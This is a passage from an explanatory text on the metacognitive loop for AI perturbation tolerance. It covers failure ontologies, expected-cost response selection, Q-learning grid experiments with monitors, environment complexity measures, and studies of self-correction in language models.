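| Retrain | The building has a new layout | The old layout will be back tomorrow |
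| Ask for help | Somebody can answer | The building is empty |
| Give up or shut down | Carrying on would burn out the motor | The parcel is urgent and another route is open |

None of these responses takes much insight. Perlis thinks this is appropriate, because the ability he wants to reproduce is mostly a matter of noticing signs of trouble. The hard part is choosing among the responses.

### Three linked ontologies

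The group first built a separate loop into each of its systems, with rules specific to that system. It then tried to write one module that a designer could attach to any existing system, which the group calls the host. The designer specifies what should happen when the host runs and what adjustments are possible. The module's reasoning from one to the other can't depend on the host's subject matter, such as trains or parcels.

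*Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, by Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, describes three ontologies for this purpose, one each for indications (signs that something is wrong), failures (the possible causes) and responses. Links within each ontology connect general concepts to more specific ones. Other links connect indications to the failures they suggest, and failures to the responses that might correct them.

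Their running example is a learning program that moves around a grid of 64 squares, two of which contain rewards. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q values, which estimate how much reward each move will eventually bring. Suppose the program moves one square to the left, to where it has always found a reward, but somebody has moved the reward. The program expected to receive the reward, to see its horizontal position fall by one, and to see its vertical position stay the same. Only the expectation about the reward turns out to be wrong. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, trace what follows:

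| Stage | General concepts | More specific result |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | The violation concerns a reward, and a value that should have changed did not | Reward not received |
| Failures | Sensor failure, or an error in a model | The predictive model (here, the Q values) no longer fits the grid |
| Responses | Modify the predictive model | Reset the Q values, make more random moves, or learn faster from each move |

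The reasoning starts with a specific reward on a grid, becomes general in the middle, and ends with an adjustment that only a Q-learning program could make. Making more random moves should help the program find the reward's new location, but learning faster may not, because the program can't learn about a location it never visits.

An earlier version of the module mapped indications directly to responses. The group added the ontology of failures because one indication can have several causes, and some causes are suspected only when several indications appear together. If the delivery robot is late, the corridor may be crowded or a wheel may be worn. If it is late and also pulls to the left, a worn wheel is the more likely cause.

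### Choosing a response, and choosing again

Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, turn the three ontologies into a Bayesian network. Each concept has a probability, and evidence about one concept changes the probabilities of those connected to it. The host's designer declares what each response costs, and the module calculates

expected cost = declared cost × (1 − probability that the response will work).

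It presumably tries the response with the lowest expected cost first, although the paper's wording, "in reverse order of their expected cost", could mean the opposite.

Suppose resetting the Q values costs 10, because the program has to learn the whole grid again, and has a 70 per cent chance of working. Making more random moves costs 4 and has a 40 per cent chance. The expected costs are 10 × 0.3 = 3 and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the program tries the random moves first.

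This formula can put a useless response first. A response with a cost of 1 and no chance of working scores 1 × 1 = 1, which places it ahead of both of the others. It is better to start with the response that has the highest ratio of chance of success to cost. To see why, let responses A and B have costs a and b and succeed independently with probabilities p and q. Trying A first has an average cost of a + (1 − p)b, because the program needs B only if A fails. Trying B first has an average cost of b + (1 − q)a. Starting with A therefore has the lower average cost when pb > qa, or p/a > q/b. In the example, the random moves have a ratio of 0.1, the reset 0.07, and the hopeless response 0. The group may have changed its rule later. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, a short summary from 2011, Cox and Perlis write that the module picks the response with the highest expected utility, but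 they give no formula.

When a response fails, the module lowers its estimate of the chance that the response will work, possibly to zero, and recalculates the other probabilities. This can change the diagnosis as well as the choice of remedy. Suppose the module assigns a 70 per cent chance that the Q values are out of date and a 30 per cent chance that the reward sensor is faulty. Relearning the grid works nine times out of ten if the Q values are out of date, and never if the sensor is faulty. The program relearns the grid and still finds no reward. The chance that the Q values were out of date and relearning failed was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that the sensor was faulty and relearning failed was 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The probability of a faulty sensor is now 0.3/0.37, or about 81 per cent, so the program should check the sensor next.

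But the module first has to determine that the response has failed. Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that this is complicated, because some repairs take time, some need information from the host, and some work only by chance. They left it as a topic for research. For example, a program that has just cleared its Q values will perform worse before it improves, so a module that evaluated the repair after a hundred moves could abandon the right one.

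### How much do different hosts have in common?

Schmill and colleagues tested, on paper, the idea of shared concepts with two very different hosts. One plays Bolo, a video game in which a tank captures gun emplacements called pillboxes. The other is the dialogue program ALFRED, in a case where it has sent the wrong train from Boston.

| | Bolo | ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An armoured pillbox destroys the tank | The user says "no", which contradicts the stored record of what the user wants |
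| Indication | Unanticipated state change | Unanticipated state change |
| Suspected failures | An error in the predictive model or in the procedure | An error in the predictive model or in the procedure |
| Successful response | Build a model of armoured pillboxes, then make a new plan | Reconsider the assumption that any train at Boston will do |

The middle rows are identical, which supports the group's view that different hosts can fail in the same general ways. But those rows also contribute little, because if a dead tank and a misunderstood request activate the same concepts, the host has to supply almost everything that distinguishes them.

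The general method can also be slower than one built for the purpose. In this account, ALFRED first treats its record of the user's wishes as the error, so it resolves the contradiction and asks for a new command. The module turns to the procedure and chooses a different train only after the user repeats the request and causes a second contradiction. The group's earlier train program, which had rules written for this situation, switched trains after the first objection.

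The designers were still adjusting the ontologies to fit their examples. In the version that Anderson and colleagues described, the tank's destruction activated a concept for death, which was linked to model errors and excessive costs, but in the later version it counts as an unanticipated state change. Schmill and colleagues expected to work through many more examples and revise the ontologies each time. That is a reasonable way to develop them, but the examples used to shape the ontologies can't be used to test whether they will fit a new host system.

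### Are a few strategies enough?

The case for the loop depends on the claim that a few general strategies are enough for most problems. In *The Role of Metacognition*, Schmill and colleagues argue that the many possible perturbations cause only a limited set of failures, and that even fewer strategies are needed to handle them. They present this as their main hypothesis and leave open how far it is true. Haidarian and colleagues are more confident, and write, based on preliminary pilot studies, that the ontologies can accommodate nearly every anomaly a system might face.

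As a claim about classification, this is almost bound to be true, because nearly any surprise is a sign of some error in a model, and a list of responses that includes asking for help and giving up covers every case. It is harder to establish how often the loop chooses a response that works. In the tank example, the general part of the loop gets as far as "amend the plan", and the host's own routines have to discover that firing at a pillbox removes its armour.

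A shared vocabulary could still save designers a lot of work. Suppose there are ten hosts, each with 20 expectations and 15 possible responses. Designers who linked expectations directly to responses would have to consider 10 × 20 × 15 = 3,000 pairs. With a common set of concepts, they would connect 10 × (20 + 15) = 350 items to those concepts and set the links among the concepts only once. But this saving depends on the same probabilities being right for every host. Anderson and colleagues did not know whether they would be, or whether each host would have to learn its own. They also reported that the links between their ontologies were still very sparse.

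Haidarian and colleagues also claim that it is easier for a system to monitor its own performance than to model the world, so they emphasize self-knowledge. For instance, a driverless vehicle can detect that it is stuck by checking whether it is moving forward as expected, even if it has no knowledge of fences or gravel.

This argument supports monitoring more strongly as a way to notice trouble than as a way to get out of it. For example, reversing helps a vehicle at a fence but may not help one on gravel. Perlis points out that a person carried off to Finland in the night would be astonished but would manage, and would eventually get home. But that person would know about telephones, police stations and airports, so the example shows the value of knowledge about the world at least as much as the value of monitoring.

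### A problem solver that diagnosed itself in 1984

The idea of attaching a monitor to a reasoning program predates the Maryland group's work. In *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Hudlicka and Lesser (1984) designed one at the University of Massachusetts for a program that tracked vehicles by sound. One module detects signs of trouble, such as contradictory results, late results or important goals left unmet. Another looks for the cause, and a third adjusts the program's settings.

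In their example, a vehicle passes eight locations. Sensor A detects it at all eight, and sensor B covers only the last four. The program rates B's data higher than A's, but B is broken and produces noise. The program builds a track through locations 1 to 4 from A's data. It then spends its time processing B's highly rated noise and never extends the track.

The monitor notices that the goal of extending the track to location 5 has gone unmet for a long time, and works backwards:

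1. A track through locations 1 to 4 exists, but one through locations 1 to 5 does not, so the process broke down between the two.
2. The program had scheduled the task of extending the track but never ran it, because other tasks had higher ratings.
3. The ratings differ because the program gives A's data less weight than B's.
4. The two sensors disagree about what was at location 5, so the monitor compares each with an ideal sensor, whose data should fit together. A's data form a single track, while B's form only fragments of two locations at most.

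The monitor's diagnosis is that B is faulty and A's weight is too low. This is much more precise than "sensor failure" because Hudlicka and Lesser gave the monitor a detailed model of how the tracking program worked. Another host program would need a new model. In 1984 they had implemented the basic model but were still working on the comparison in step 3, so part of this example was only a design.

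The Maryland loop needs much less information about its host, so its diagnoses are vaguer. A vague diagnosis may be good enough when there are two sensors, since the program can try ignoring each in turn. With fifty sensors, it would probably be worth building the model.

### The case for preparing in advance

Schmill and colleagues use the term "defensive design" for listing possible faults and writing a remedy for each. They think this approach often fails, and cite the driverless vehicles in the 2004 Grand Challenge as an example. All fifteen had qualified by completing a mile-long obstacle course, but each met something in the desert that it could not handle.

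The next race weakens this example. In October 2005, after eighteen months of redesign and testing, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Designers don't have to foresee every fault if they can test a system, find out what goes wrong and try again. A specific remedy is also faster than a general one, and engineers can test it before anyone depends on it. Testing beforehand matters most for a system that can't try again after it fails, such as a spacecraft that lands too hard. The Bolo tank, by contrast, can learn from its own destruction because the game supplies another tank.

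Haidarian and colleagues object that conventional fault-detection systems tend to use very specific fixes, which limits them to particular problems. They are right, but a few familiar faults may cause most of a system's trouble. A robot that meets a jammed lift every week should have a rule for jammed lifts and use the general loop for problems its rules don't cover.

A system can also prepare by planning for uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the door to room 12 is locked. Fetching the key card now takes ten seconds, and coming back for it later would take two minutes. Going without the card would add 0.2 × 120 = 24 seconds on average, so the robot should take it. The plan covers both cases, so neither is an anomaly. But ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to plan for, and nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought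 of.

### The case for learning all the time

A system that learns continuously doesn't have to decide that anything is wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate of how long a corridor takes to cross moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the corridor used to take eight minutes and now takes ten, the estimate will reach 9.8 after 22 trips, without any expectation, violation or diagnosis. For slow changes like the wear on a wheel, this is simpler than the loop and may work just as well.

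Perlis complains that such systems don't know why they are learning, so they can't decide what to learn or when. After a sudden change they have to unlearn old habits one step at a time, though it would be better to discard them and start again. Haidarian and colleagues add that reinforcement learners have to keep exploring, sometimes taking an action that looks worse than the best one known. A system with a loop can carry on as usual until something goes wrong.

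But such a system can miss improvements. Suppose the caretaker opens a door that would cut the robot's route from eight minutes to five. The robot keeps using its old route, which takes the eight minutes it expects, so it detects no anomaly. At a hundred deliveries a week, it loses five hours a week. Anderson and colleagues count unexpectedly fast progress as an anomaly, but the robot won't detect this one unless it tries the door. It needs to explore sometimes even when all its expectations hold, or somebody has to tell it about the door.

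Perlis proposes using the loop to decide when a system should start training and to check whether the training is working, rather than to replace learning.

### Where do the expectations come from?

Perlis acknowledges that the loop might only move the problem of brittleness elsewhere. If forming good expectations were as hard as building an intelligent system, the loop would help little. His MCL hypothesis (MCL is short for metacognitive loop) includes the assumption that forming good expectations is easier than that.

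According to Haidarian and colleagues, the host's designer supplies the first expectations, and the system later adjusts them or learns new ones. The designer therefore still needs some of the foresight that the loop was supposed to make unnecessary. They have to know what counts as success, but they don't have to anticipate everything that could prevent it.

Even this can require many expectations. The simulated Mars rover on which the group planned to test the module had seven actions and eight sensors and state variables, so there were 56 possible expectations about how one action affects one reading. Many of them depend on the circumstances. For example, a rover should move forward when it drives, unless its wheels are slipping as it climbs out of a crater. If each expectation had one version for firm ground and another for loose ground, there would be 112.

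The rover can avoid some of this work by generating expectations from the action descriptions its planner already uses. But then the same mistake can affect both the plan and the check. If the planner's description of driving wrongly includes wheel slip as normal, the rover will plan badly and also expect the bad result. Expectations learned from experience have a similar defect. If a delivery robot first learned how long its routes take when a wheel was already worn, it will treat slow deliveries as normal.

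More expectations also mean more false alarms. If a system checks 50 expectations, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of appearing violated when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent per check. Waiting for three violations in a row would almost eliminate these alarms, but the system would be slower to detect real problems.

### What if the monitor itself is wrong?

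The loop can change the host's plans, models and settings, but its own general concepts stay as the designers left them. If a failure fits none of these concepts, the loop is as brittle as any other program, except that it can ask for help. The loop may also rely on the host's sensors, in which case a wheel counter that misleads the robot when its wheels spin in place will mislead the loop too.

The loop can monitor its own repairs, but it can't detect a crash of its own program. A second monitor could, but it would then need a monitor of its own. Engineers usually end this chain with something very simple that has few ways to fail, such as a timer that restarts the computer unless the program resets the timer every few seconds. The timer can't diagnose anything.

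A working monitor can also do harm. Schmill and colleagues cite psychological research which found that too much introspection can make people's decisions worse. They reply that this may be true only when the underlying process is working properly, and that the loop intervenes only after a violation. But in a false alarm, the loop intervenes even though the host is working properly. If it then resets the Q values, the program loses everything it has learned, so a cautious designer would have the program save a copy of them first.

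### Do language models notice their own mistakes?

Large language models have no separate monitor of this kind, but a model can read what it has written so far and correct it. Early attempts at this were discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89 after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

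Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separated noticing a mistake from knowing how to fix it. Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. The 14 models he tested could often correct an error in the user's message but miss it in their own answer, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it without a prompt. The note stage of the loop is meant to fill that gap. However, Tsui planted the errors, and a model may find it harder to recognise a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding.

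Newer models learn during training to check their own work. DeepSeek trained its R1 models, released in January 2025, by rewarding correct final answers, and the models began to go back over earlier steps without being shown how. They can correct themselves in use without outside feedback, though their training depended on a great deal of such feedback.

It is less clear how many mistakes such rechecking repairs. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems, found that after reaching a first answer, the models mostly confirmed it and rarely changed it. Training on examples with more rechecking helped mainly by improving the models' first answers. A model that has misread a question can misread it again when it checks, much as the same wheel counter can mislead the robot's monitor. For a model that writes programs, running the code is a more independent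 check, because the result doesn't depend on how the model reads its own code.

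## How is perturbation tolerance measured, and what have the experiments shown?

The dialogue program and the Bolo tank show that a monitor can help, but a few worked cases can't show how much or how often it helps. To find that out, a researcher has to measure both how well a system performs after a change and how hard the change was to cope with. A delivery robot that loses a tenth of its speed when someone moves a chair has done worse than one that loses a tenth when someone rebuilds the third floor.

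Anderson's 2004 paper is mostly about measuring how difficult an environment is. Researchers already had artificial test worlds such as Tileworld, where a simulated agent fills holes with tiles and the experimenter can set how often objects appear and disappear. But those settings have no obvious equivalent in Phoenix, a test world about fighting forest fires, so it is hard to compare results from the two. He wanted measures that would apply to any environment people can describe part by part. The parts might be squares of floor, records in a database, or web pages, with linked pages counting as neighbours.

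### Measuring a very small world

He proposed five basic measures of an environment:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Size, n | Count the squares |
| Information density, ρ | Take the average number of facts that hold in a square |
| Variability, V | For each pair of squares, count the facts that hold in one but not the other, and divide by the distance between them. Add up the results |
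| Volatility, δ | For each square at each moment, count the facts that differ from those at moment 1, and divide by the number of the moment. Add up the results |
| Inconsistency, I | Take the share of the initial facts that directly contradict the agent's initial beliefs |

Only facts that the agent can perceive count, so a robot with better sensors has a more complex environment by these measures.

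For example, in a corridor of three squares, square 1 has a carpet and a door, square 2 has only a carpet, and square 3 has a carpet, a door and a parcel. The three squares contain six facts, so the density is 2. Squares 1 and 2 differ by one fact and are one step apart, which adds 1 to the variability. Squares 2 and 3 differ by two facts and are also one step apart, which adds 2. Squares 1 and 3 differ by one fact but are two steps apart, which adds ½. The variability is therefore 3.5. If the robot wrongly believes that square 1 has no door, one fact in six contradicts its beliefs, so the inconsistency is 1/6.

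Anderson combines the measures into an overall complexity:

C = n × ρ × V × δ × (I + 1)

If nothing in the corridor ever changes, δ is 0 and the formula gives a complexity of 0. To avoid this, he defines C as the product of the measures that aren't zero. Leaving out δ gives 3 × 2 × 3.5 × 7/6 = 24.5.

Now suppose the test lasts two moments, and somebody removes the parcel at the second. One fact has changed, and dividing by 2 gives a volatility of 0.5. With the starting density and variability, C falls to 12.25. By this measure, removing the parcel halves the corridor's complexity, although he introduced volatility because a changing environment is harder to deal with than a stable one.

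Adding 1 to the volatility, as he already does to the inconsistency, fixes this. It gives 24.5 for the unchanging corridor and 24.5 × 1.5 = 36.75 for the other.

Another odd feature of volatility is that early changes count for more. A fact that changes at moment 2 and stays changed until moment 10 contributes 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9, while one that changes at moment 10 contributes 0.1. In most tests of perturbation tolerance, the change comes late, after the system has learned to do its job.

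The problem with numbers below 1 also affects the main example in the 2004 paper, a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Three facts describe each square: its horizontal position, its vertical position and its reward. Anderson gives the grid a variability of 0.36, so with no volatility or inconsistency its complexity is 64 × 3 × 0.36, or about 69. If all 64 squares were identical, the variability would be zero and would drop out of the product, leaving a higher complexity of 192.

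He got 0.36 by dividing the average difference between two squares (about 2 facts) by the average distance between them (5.5 steps). His definition is a sum over all 2,016 pairs, which would be more than 700. The varied grid would then correctly score higher than the uniform one. But a sum over pairs also grows quickly with the number of squares, which is already in the formula as n. He called the formula a preliminary suggestion and thought that adding some of the measures, or weighting them differently, might work better.

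### From complexity to tolerance

To measure performance, he considers a search for 100 lost hikers. If T is the number found, P the share found, t the time taken and A the share of the area covered, the score is

M = (T × P) / (t × A).

Suppose 100 hikers are lost. A searcher who finds 50 of them in ten hours while covering half the area scores (50 × 0.5)/(10 × 0.5) = 5. A searcher who finds 50 in the same time but covers the whole area scores only 2.5. The second score is lower because that searcher passed the other 50 hikers without seeing them, whereas the first could still find the rest at the same pace in the unsearched half.

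Anderson then defines complexity tolerance as the change in complexity divided by the change in performance. Suppose that complexity rises by 12, and four delivery robots start at 20 parcels an hour:

| New rate | Complexity ÷ performance | Performance ÷ complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −6 | −0.17 |
| 19 | −12 | −0.08 |
| 20 | Undefined | 0 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.08 |

His ratio is undefined for the robot that loses nothing, because the denominator is zero. Inverting the fraction, as in the last column, avoids this and ranks the robots correctly.

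### A learner whose rewards change

The group's main experiment, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2006, used the same 8-by-8 grid. Two opposite corners contain rewards, at least one of which is positive. The program moves one square at a time and restarts from a random empty square whenever it collects a reward.

The program uses Q-learning, and after each move it updates that move's entry in its table of Q values:

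new Q = old Q + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best Q from the next square − old Q)

The 0.5 determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the 0.9 makes distant rewards worth less than near ones. Suppose a corner has a reward of 10, nothing of value follows it, and all Q values start at 0. The move into the corner has a Q value of 5 after the first visit, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. A move to the square beside the corner earns no reward itself, but once the best Q value there is 5, the move's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Moves farther away gain value in the same way, until the highest Q values lead to the reward even from distant squares. The program makes the move with the highest Q value 95 per cent of the time and a random move otherwise, to keep exploring.

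The researchers let the program make 10,000 moves, which was enough to learn a good but imperfect route from each square. They then abruptly changed the rewards and let it make another 10,000 moves. They tested 22 such changes and ran each one 20 times, for 440 runs per version of the program.

They measured performance as the reward collected per move, divided by the most that an ideal program could collect. The rewards were 10 and −10, and the good corner was seven moves away on average, so the ideal was 10/7, or about 1.43 per move. A score of 0.5 means the program collected about 0.71 per move. It could never score 1, because a twentieth of its moves were random.

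To rate the size of each change, Anderson and colleagues devised the formula

degree = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻.

T is the number of squares where the best direction changes, V⁺ the number of rewards that go from negative to positive, and V⁻ the number that go from positive to negative. Swapping rewards of 10 and −10 reverses the best direction everywhere. The researchers count all 64 squares for simplicity, so the degree is 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8, the largest in the study. When rewards of 19 and 21 are swapped, they count no changes of direction or sign, so the degree is 0.

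A reward that becomes positive counts three times as much because the program has learned to avoid that corner. To find the improvement directly after a restart, the program has to start on one of the two squares next to the corner, out of 62 empty squares, and then make a random move into it. The chance is 2/62 × 0.05 × 1/4, or about 1 in 2,500, plus a little for longer random routes. A reward that becomes negative is easier to discover because the program is still heading for it. If the move into the corner has a value of 10 and the reward drops to −10, the value falls to 0 after one visit and −5 after two.

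The standard program did worse after larger changes. The correlation between the degree of change and performance was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The exact figure depends on the weights in the formula, for which the researchers give reasons but no derivation.

### What the monitors added

The researchers then added monitors that compared the program's rewards with what it expected. Each monitor responded only after three anomalies. The table gives average performance after the change, over all 10,000 moves and, where the researchers reported it, over the last 2,000:

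| Version | Response | All 10,000 | Last 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | None, as it has no monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | Clear the Q values and start again | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive monitor | The same, but it also watches for slow or falling rewards | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Make 80 per cent of moves at random for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
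| Decaying exploration | Start at 80 per cent and return gradually to 5 | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Most elaborate monitor | Clear the Q values or explore more, depending on how serious the anomalies are | 0.567 | Not reported |

The most elaborate monitor improved the average by 0.037, or about 7 per cent, and the simple one by less than 3 per cent, but the gains varied widely between cases. The simple monitor's advantage over the standard learner increased with the degree of the change (correlation 0.79). After the change of degree 8, the simple monitor recovered far better than the standard learner.

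The simple monitor hurt performance after small changes. When rewards of 19 and 21 change places, the old routes are still good, but after three unexpected rewards the monitor clears everything the program has learned. Performance then drops well below the standard learner's until the program relearns the grid. The sensitive monitor could make this worse by reacting to minor fluctuations, and in some runs it went through three or four complete sets of Q values.

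The most elaborate monitor is meant to avoid such overreactions by scoring each anomaly. A drop in reward from 25 to 5 scores 3 points, so three such anomalies total 9. The monitor clears the table if the total exceeds 7. A drop from 21 to 19 scores only 1 point, so three of those total 3. In that case the monitor raises the share of random moves by 30 percentage points and then lets it return to normal.

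This system can also underestimate a large change. An unusually long wait for a reward always adds 2 points, so three long waits add up to 6 and lead only to more exploration, even if both rewards have changed sign. This is one reason the elaborate monitor sometimes did worse than the sensitive one after the largest changes.

The researchers' accounts differ on whether the elaborate monitor ever did worse than having no monitor. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues wrote that it did as well as or better than the standard learner in all cases. In their 2007 summary of the same study, they mentioned some under-performance after mid-range changes, and Haidarian and colleagues repeated this in 2010. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall average, but it matters to a designer who expects mostly mid-range changes.

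### How far to trust the averages

The results for the two exploration strategies depend heavily on the length of the test. Steady exploration had the lowest average over 10,000 moves but the highest over the last 2,000. It averaged 0.020 less per move than the standard learner, a total of 200 over the whole period. If its final lead of 0.10 per move had continued, it would have caught up after another 2,000 moves. A test that stopped 2,000 moves after the change would have shown mainly the losses from exploring.

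The averages also depend on the mix of changes, since all 22 count equally. Suppose a monitor gains 0.10 after a large change and loses 0.02 after a small one. It helps on average only if more than one change in six is large, because 0.10 × 1/6 equals 0.02 × 5/6. The right mix for a real robot depends on its building and can't be determined from the 22 combinations of rewards.

The researchers give significance levels for their correlations but not for the differences between the averages in the table. They also designed the later monitors to correct weaknesses in the earlier ones, then tested them on the same 22 changes, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the point system to those changes. Holding back a few changes for a final test would have helped to show whether it did.

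The study could also have compared the monitors with a standard learner that always made more of its moves at random, for example 10 or 15 per cent. Its standard learner always used 5 per cent, so some of the monitors' advantage may come from exploring more, which a designer could arrange without a monitor.

Anderson and colleagues also tested two other learning methods, SARSA and Prioritized Sweeping, and found that changes affected them much as they affected Q-learning. They inferred from this similarity that monitoring would help these methods as much as it helped Q-learning. Schmill and colleagues later conceded that the grid learner has so few ways to fail, and so few possible responses, that a designer could easily have anticipated all of the monitoring and built it into the learner. The experiment therefore supports checking performance and adjusting the response to suit the problem,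 but it provides little evidence about whether a general monitor is needed.

### When is a monitor worth having?

Anderson and colleagues conclude that, even with some false alarms, monitoring improves performance when

true detections × average value of each > false alarms × average cost of each.

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor detects four real faults a month and raises 20 false alarms. Catching each fault early saves 30 deliveries. If the robot responds to every alarm with a short wheel test that makes it miss two deliveries, it gains 4 × 30 = 120 deliveries and loses 20 × 2 = 40 to false alarms. If it instead relearns its map of the building after every alarm and misses ten deliveries each time, it loses 200, so it would do better without the monitor. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so a designer who can't reduce false alarms can still make the monitor worthwhile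 by choosing a first response that loses fewer deliveries.

A correct detection can also lead to a harmful response. When the rewards of 19 and 21 were swapped, the simple monitor correctly detected a change, but clearing the Q values made performance worse. The inequality accounts for such cases if they enter the average with a negative value.

The researchers also wanted to include the memory and computing time that a monitor uses. They propose

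benefit = (P − F × I + D × V) × Q/R,

where the letters have new meanings. P is performance without the monitor, F × I is the total cost of false alarms, and D × V is the total value of true detections. R is the amount of resources used, and Q is how much a unit of performance is worth compared with a unit of resources.

Their example compares a system that produces one unit of performance from one unit of resources with a monitored system that produces two units from ten. The first is five times as efficient. They suppose that a unit of performance is worth $1.00 and a unit of resources costs $0.10, which makes Q 10. They conclude that the systems' relative value is 1 to 2 instead of 5 to 1.

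The formula doesn't support this conclusion. It gives 1 × 10/1 = 10 for the first system and 2 × 10/10 = 2 for the second, which is still 5 to 1. Multiplying both results by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

Subtracting the cost of the resources from the value of the performance gives a more sensible comparison. The first system is worth $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90, and the monitored one is worth $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00. The monitored system is slightly better, as the researchers wanted to show, but if resources cost more than about 11 cents a unit, the first system is better. This hardly matters in the grid experiment, because the monitors needed almost no extra computing.

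### Contradictions, unknown words and goals

The changes in the grid were fairly gentle. A Q table contains one number for each move, and new experience changes that number, so the table can't hold both a sentence and its negation. The squares and moves stay the same throughout, so the program never has to read an unfamiliar word. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, which is unambiguous, and it can always reach a positive reward. Its information about its own position is always correct.

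Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that none of these changes was a barrier perturbation, which blocks all further progress. The standard learner never stops learning and exploring, so it should eventually adapt without help, whereas a dialogue program that doesn't know the word "Metro" won't learn it by waiting.

The researchers expected monitoring to matter more for systems that can't learn all the time. A spacecraft can't safely explore by making random moves, and a program that learns to recognise patterns can drift if it meets a long run of borderline cases. This is plausible, but the experiment included no such system. If the researchers had frozen the Q table after 10,000 moves, the program would have kept following its old routes after every change, so even a crude monitor would have done better after a large change. Measuring how often the monitor restarted learning when nothing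 was wrong would have been more informative.

The group's other pilot studies provide evidence about words and contradictions. Anderson and colleagues describe the repairs to train requests as improved performance, but they base this claim on worked examples. One could measure the improvement by giving the original and enhanced programs the same 100 requests, some with unknown names, and counting the completed requests and the questions users had to answer.

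Before it discovered the effect of firing, the program in the tank study compared its failures with its earlier successes and found that the pillbox's armour was the important difference. It had no record of an action that reduced armour, so Haidarian and colleagues had it rank its actions by how likely they were to help and try them in that order until one worked. They don't report how many tanks it lost, or how a program that tried its actions in random order would have done.

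Another pilot study used a neural network to steer a simulated vehicle. A monitor recorded each collision and its circumstances, and could retrain the network on selected examples or restart it with different settings. Anderson and colleagues report that the vehicle behaved better during training and learned faster, but they give no figures. In later work with simulated search-and-rescue robots, when collisions increased, the monitor adjusted the robot's speed, distance from obstacles and planning time.

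Perlis and Cox reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved all five kinds of system in which the group had tried it: the learner, the dialogue program, the tank, the navigation system and a commonsense reasoner. They didn't include measurements of the improvements. The results also only weakly support Haidarian and colleagues' confidence in a general module, because each system had a custom-made monitor, and their success doesn't show that another system could use a standard one.

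The group later attached a prototype of the general module to robots, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue program. To support the claim of generality, the group would need to show how each system performed with the module, without it, and with a monitor built specially for that system. In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis acknowledged that current approaches to metacognition suffer from "numerous problems and lack of detail", and used the loop as one of two examples. A search found no independent replication of the 2006 experiment.

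### A later test of noticing

The best later measurements cover only the first part of the loop, noticing that something has changed. Paisner, Perlis and Cox tested this step in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, using a planner that delivers packages by truck and aeroplane. Unlike the grid learner, this planner describes its world in logical sentences, such as one stating that a package is inside a truck.

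At every step, their detector counts the sentences of each type, for example how many packages are inside trucks. It compares the pattern in recent counts with the pattern at the start, when everything was normal, and reports an anomaly if the two differ by more than a threshold. It doesn't need a separate expectation for each action.

A person normally has to choose that threshold, but Paisner and colleagues had the program set its own. It grouped the normal measurements around a few typical examples and found the most unusual one. It then classed later measurements as anomalous if they belonged to an even more unusual example.

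The researchers gave the detector 500 normal plans and a stretch of 100 that could include altered ones, which the planner had made without the action of unloading an aeroplane. They repeated the test without the action of unloading a truck, and then with both changes at different times. For each of the three sets of data, they varied the share of altered plans in the stretch from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and ran 50 trials at each of the 11 levels, for a total of 1,650 trials.

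The researchers scored the results by combining the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalous steps the detector found. On all three sets, the threshold the program chose did slightly worse than the best one the researchers could pick by hand. But to pick the best one, they had to know which plans were altered, and a robot at work wouldn't have that information. To choose its own threshold, the program needed only an initial period in which nothing was wrong.

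The detector could also distinguish the two changes. Except at the beginning and end of each altered stretch, measurements taken with the truck action missing matched different typical examples from those taken with the aeroplane action missing. A monitor could use this difference to decide which vehicle to investigate first.

This test is more demanding than the grid in one respect, because the detector had to recognise a change in the planner's abilities from indirect signs. However, Paisner and colleagues included only cases in which the planner found a plan. If a package was already inside an aeroplane and the planner had lost the ability to unload it, the package could not be delivered and the case never reached the detector. Failure to find a plan is already a clear sign of trouble, so leaving these cases out makes little difference to a test of detection. It would matter a great deal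 in a test of recovery, which the researchers did not attempt.
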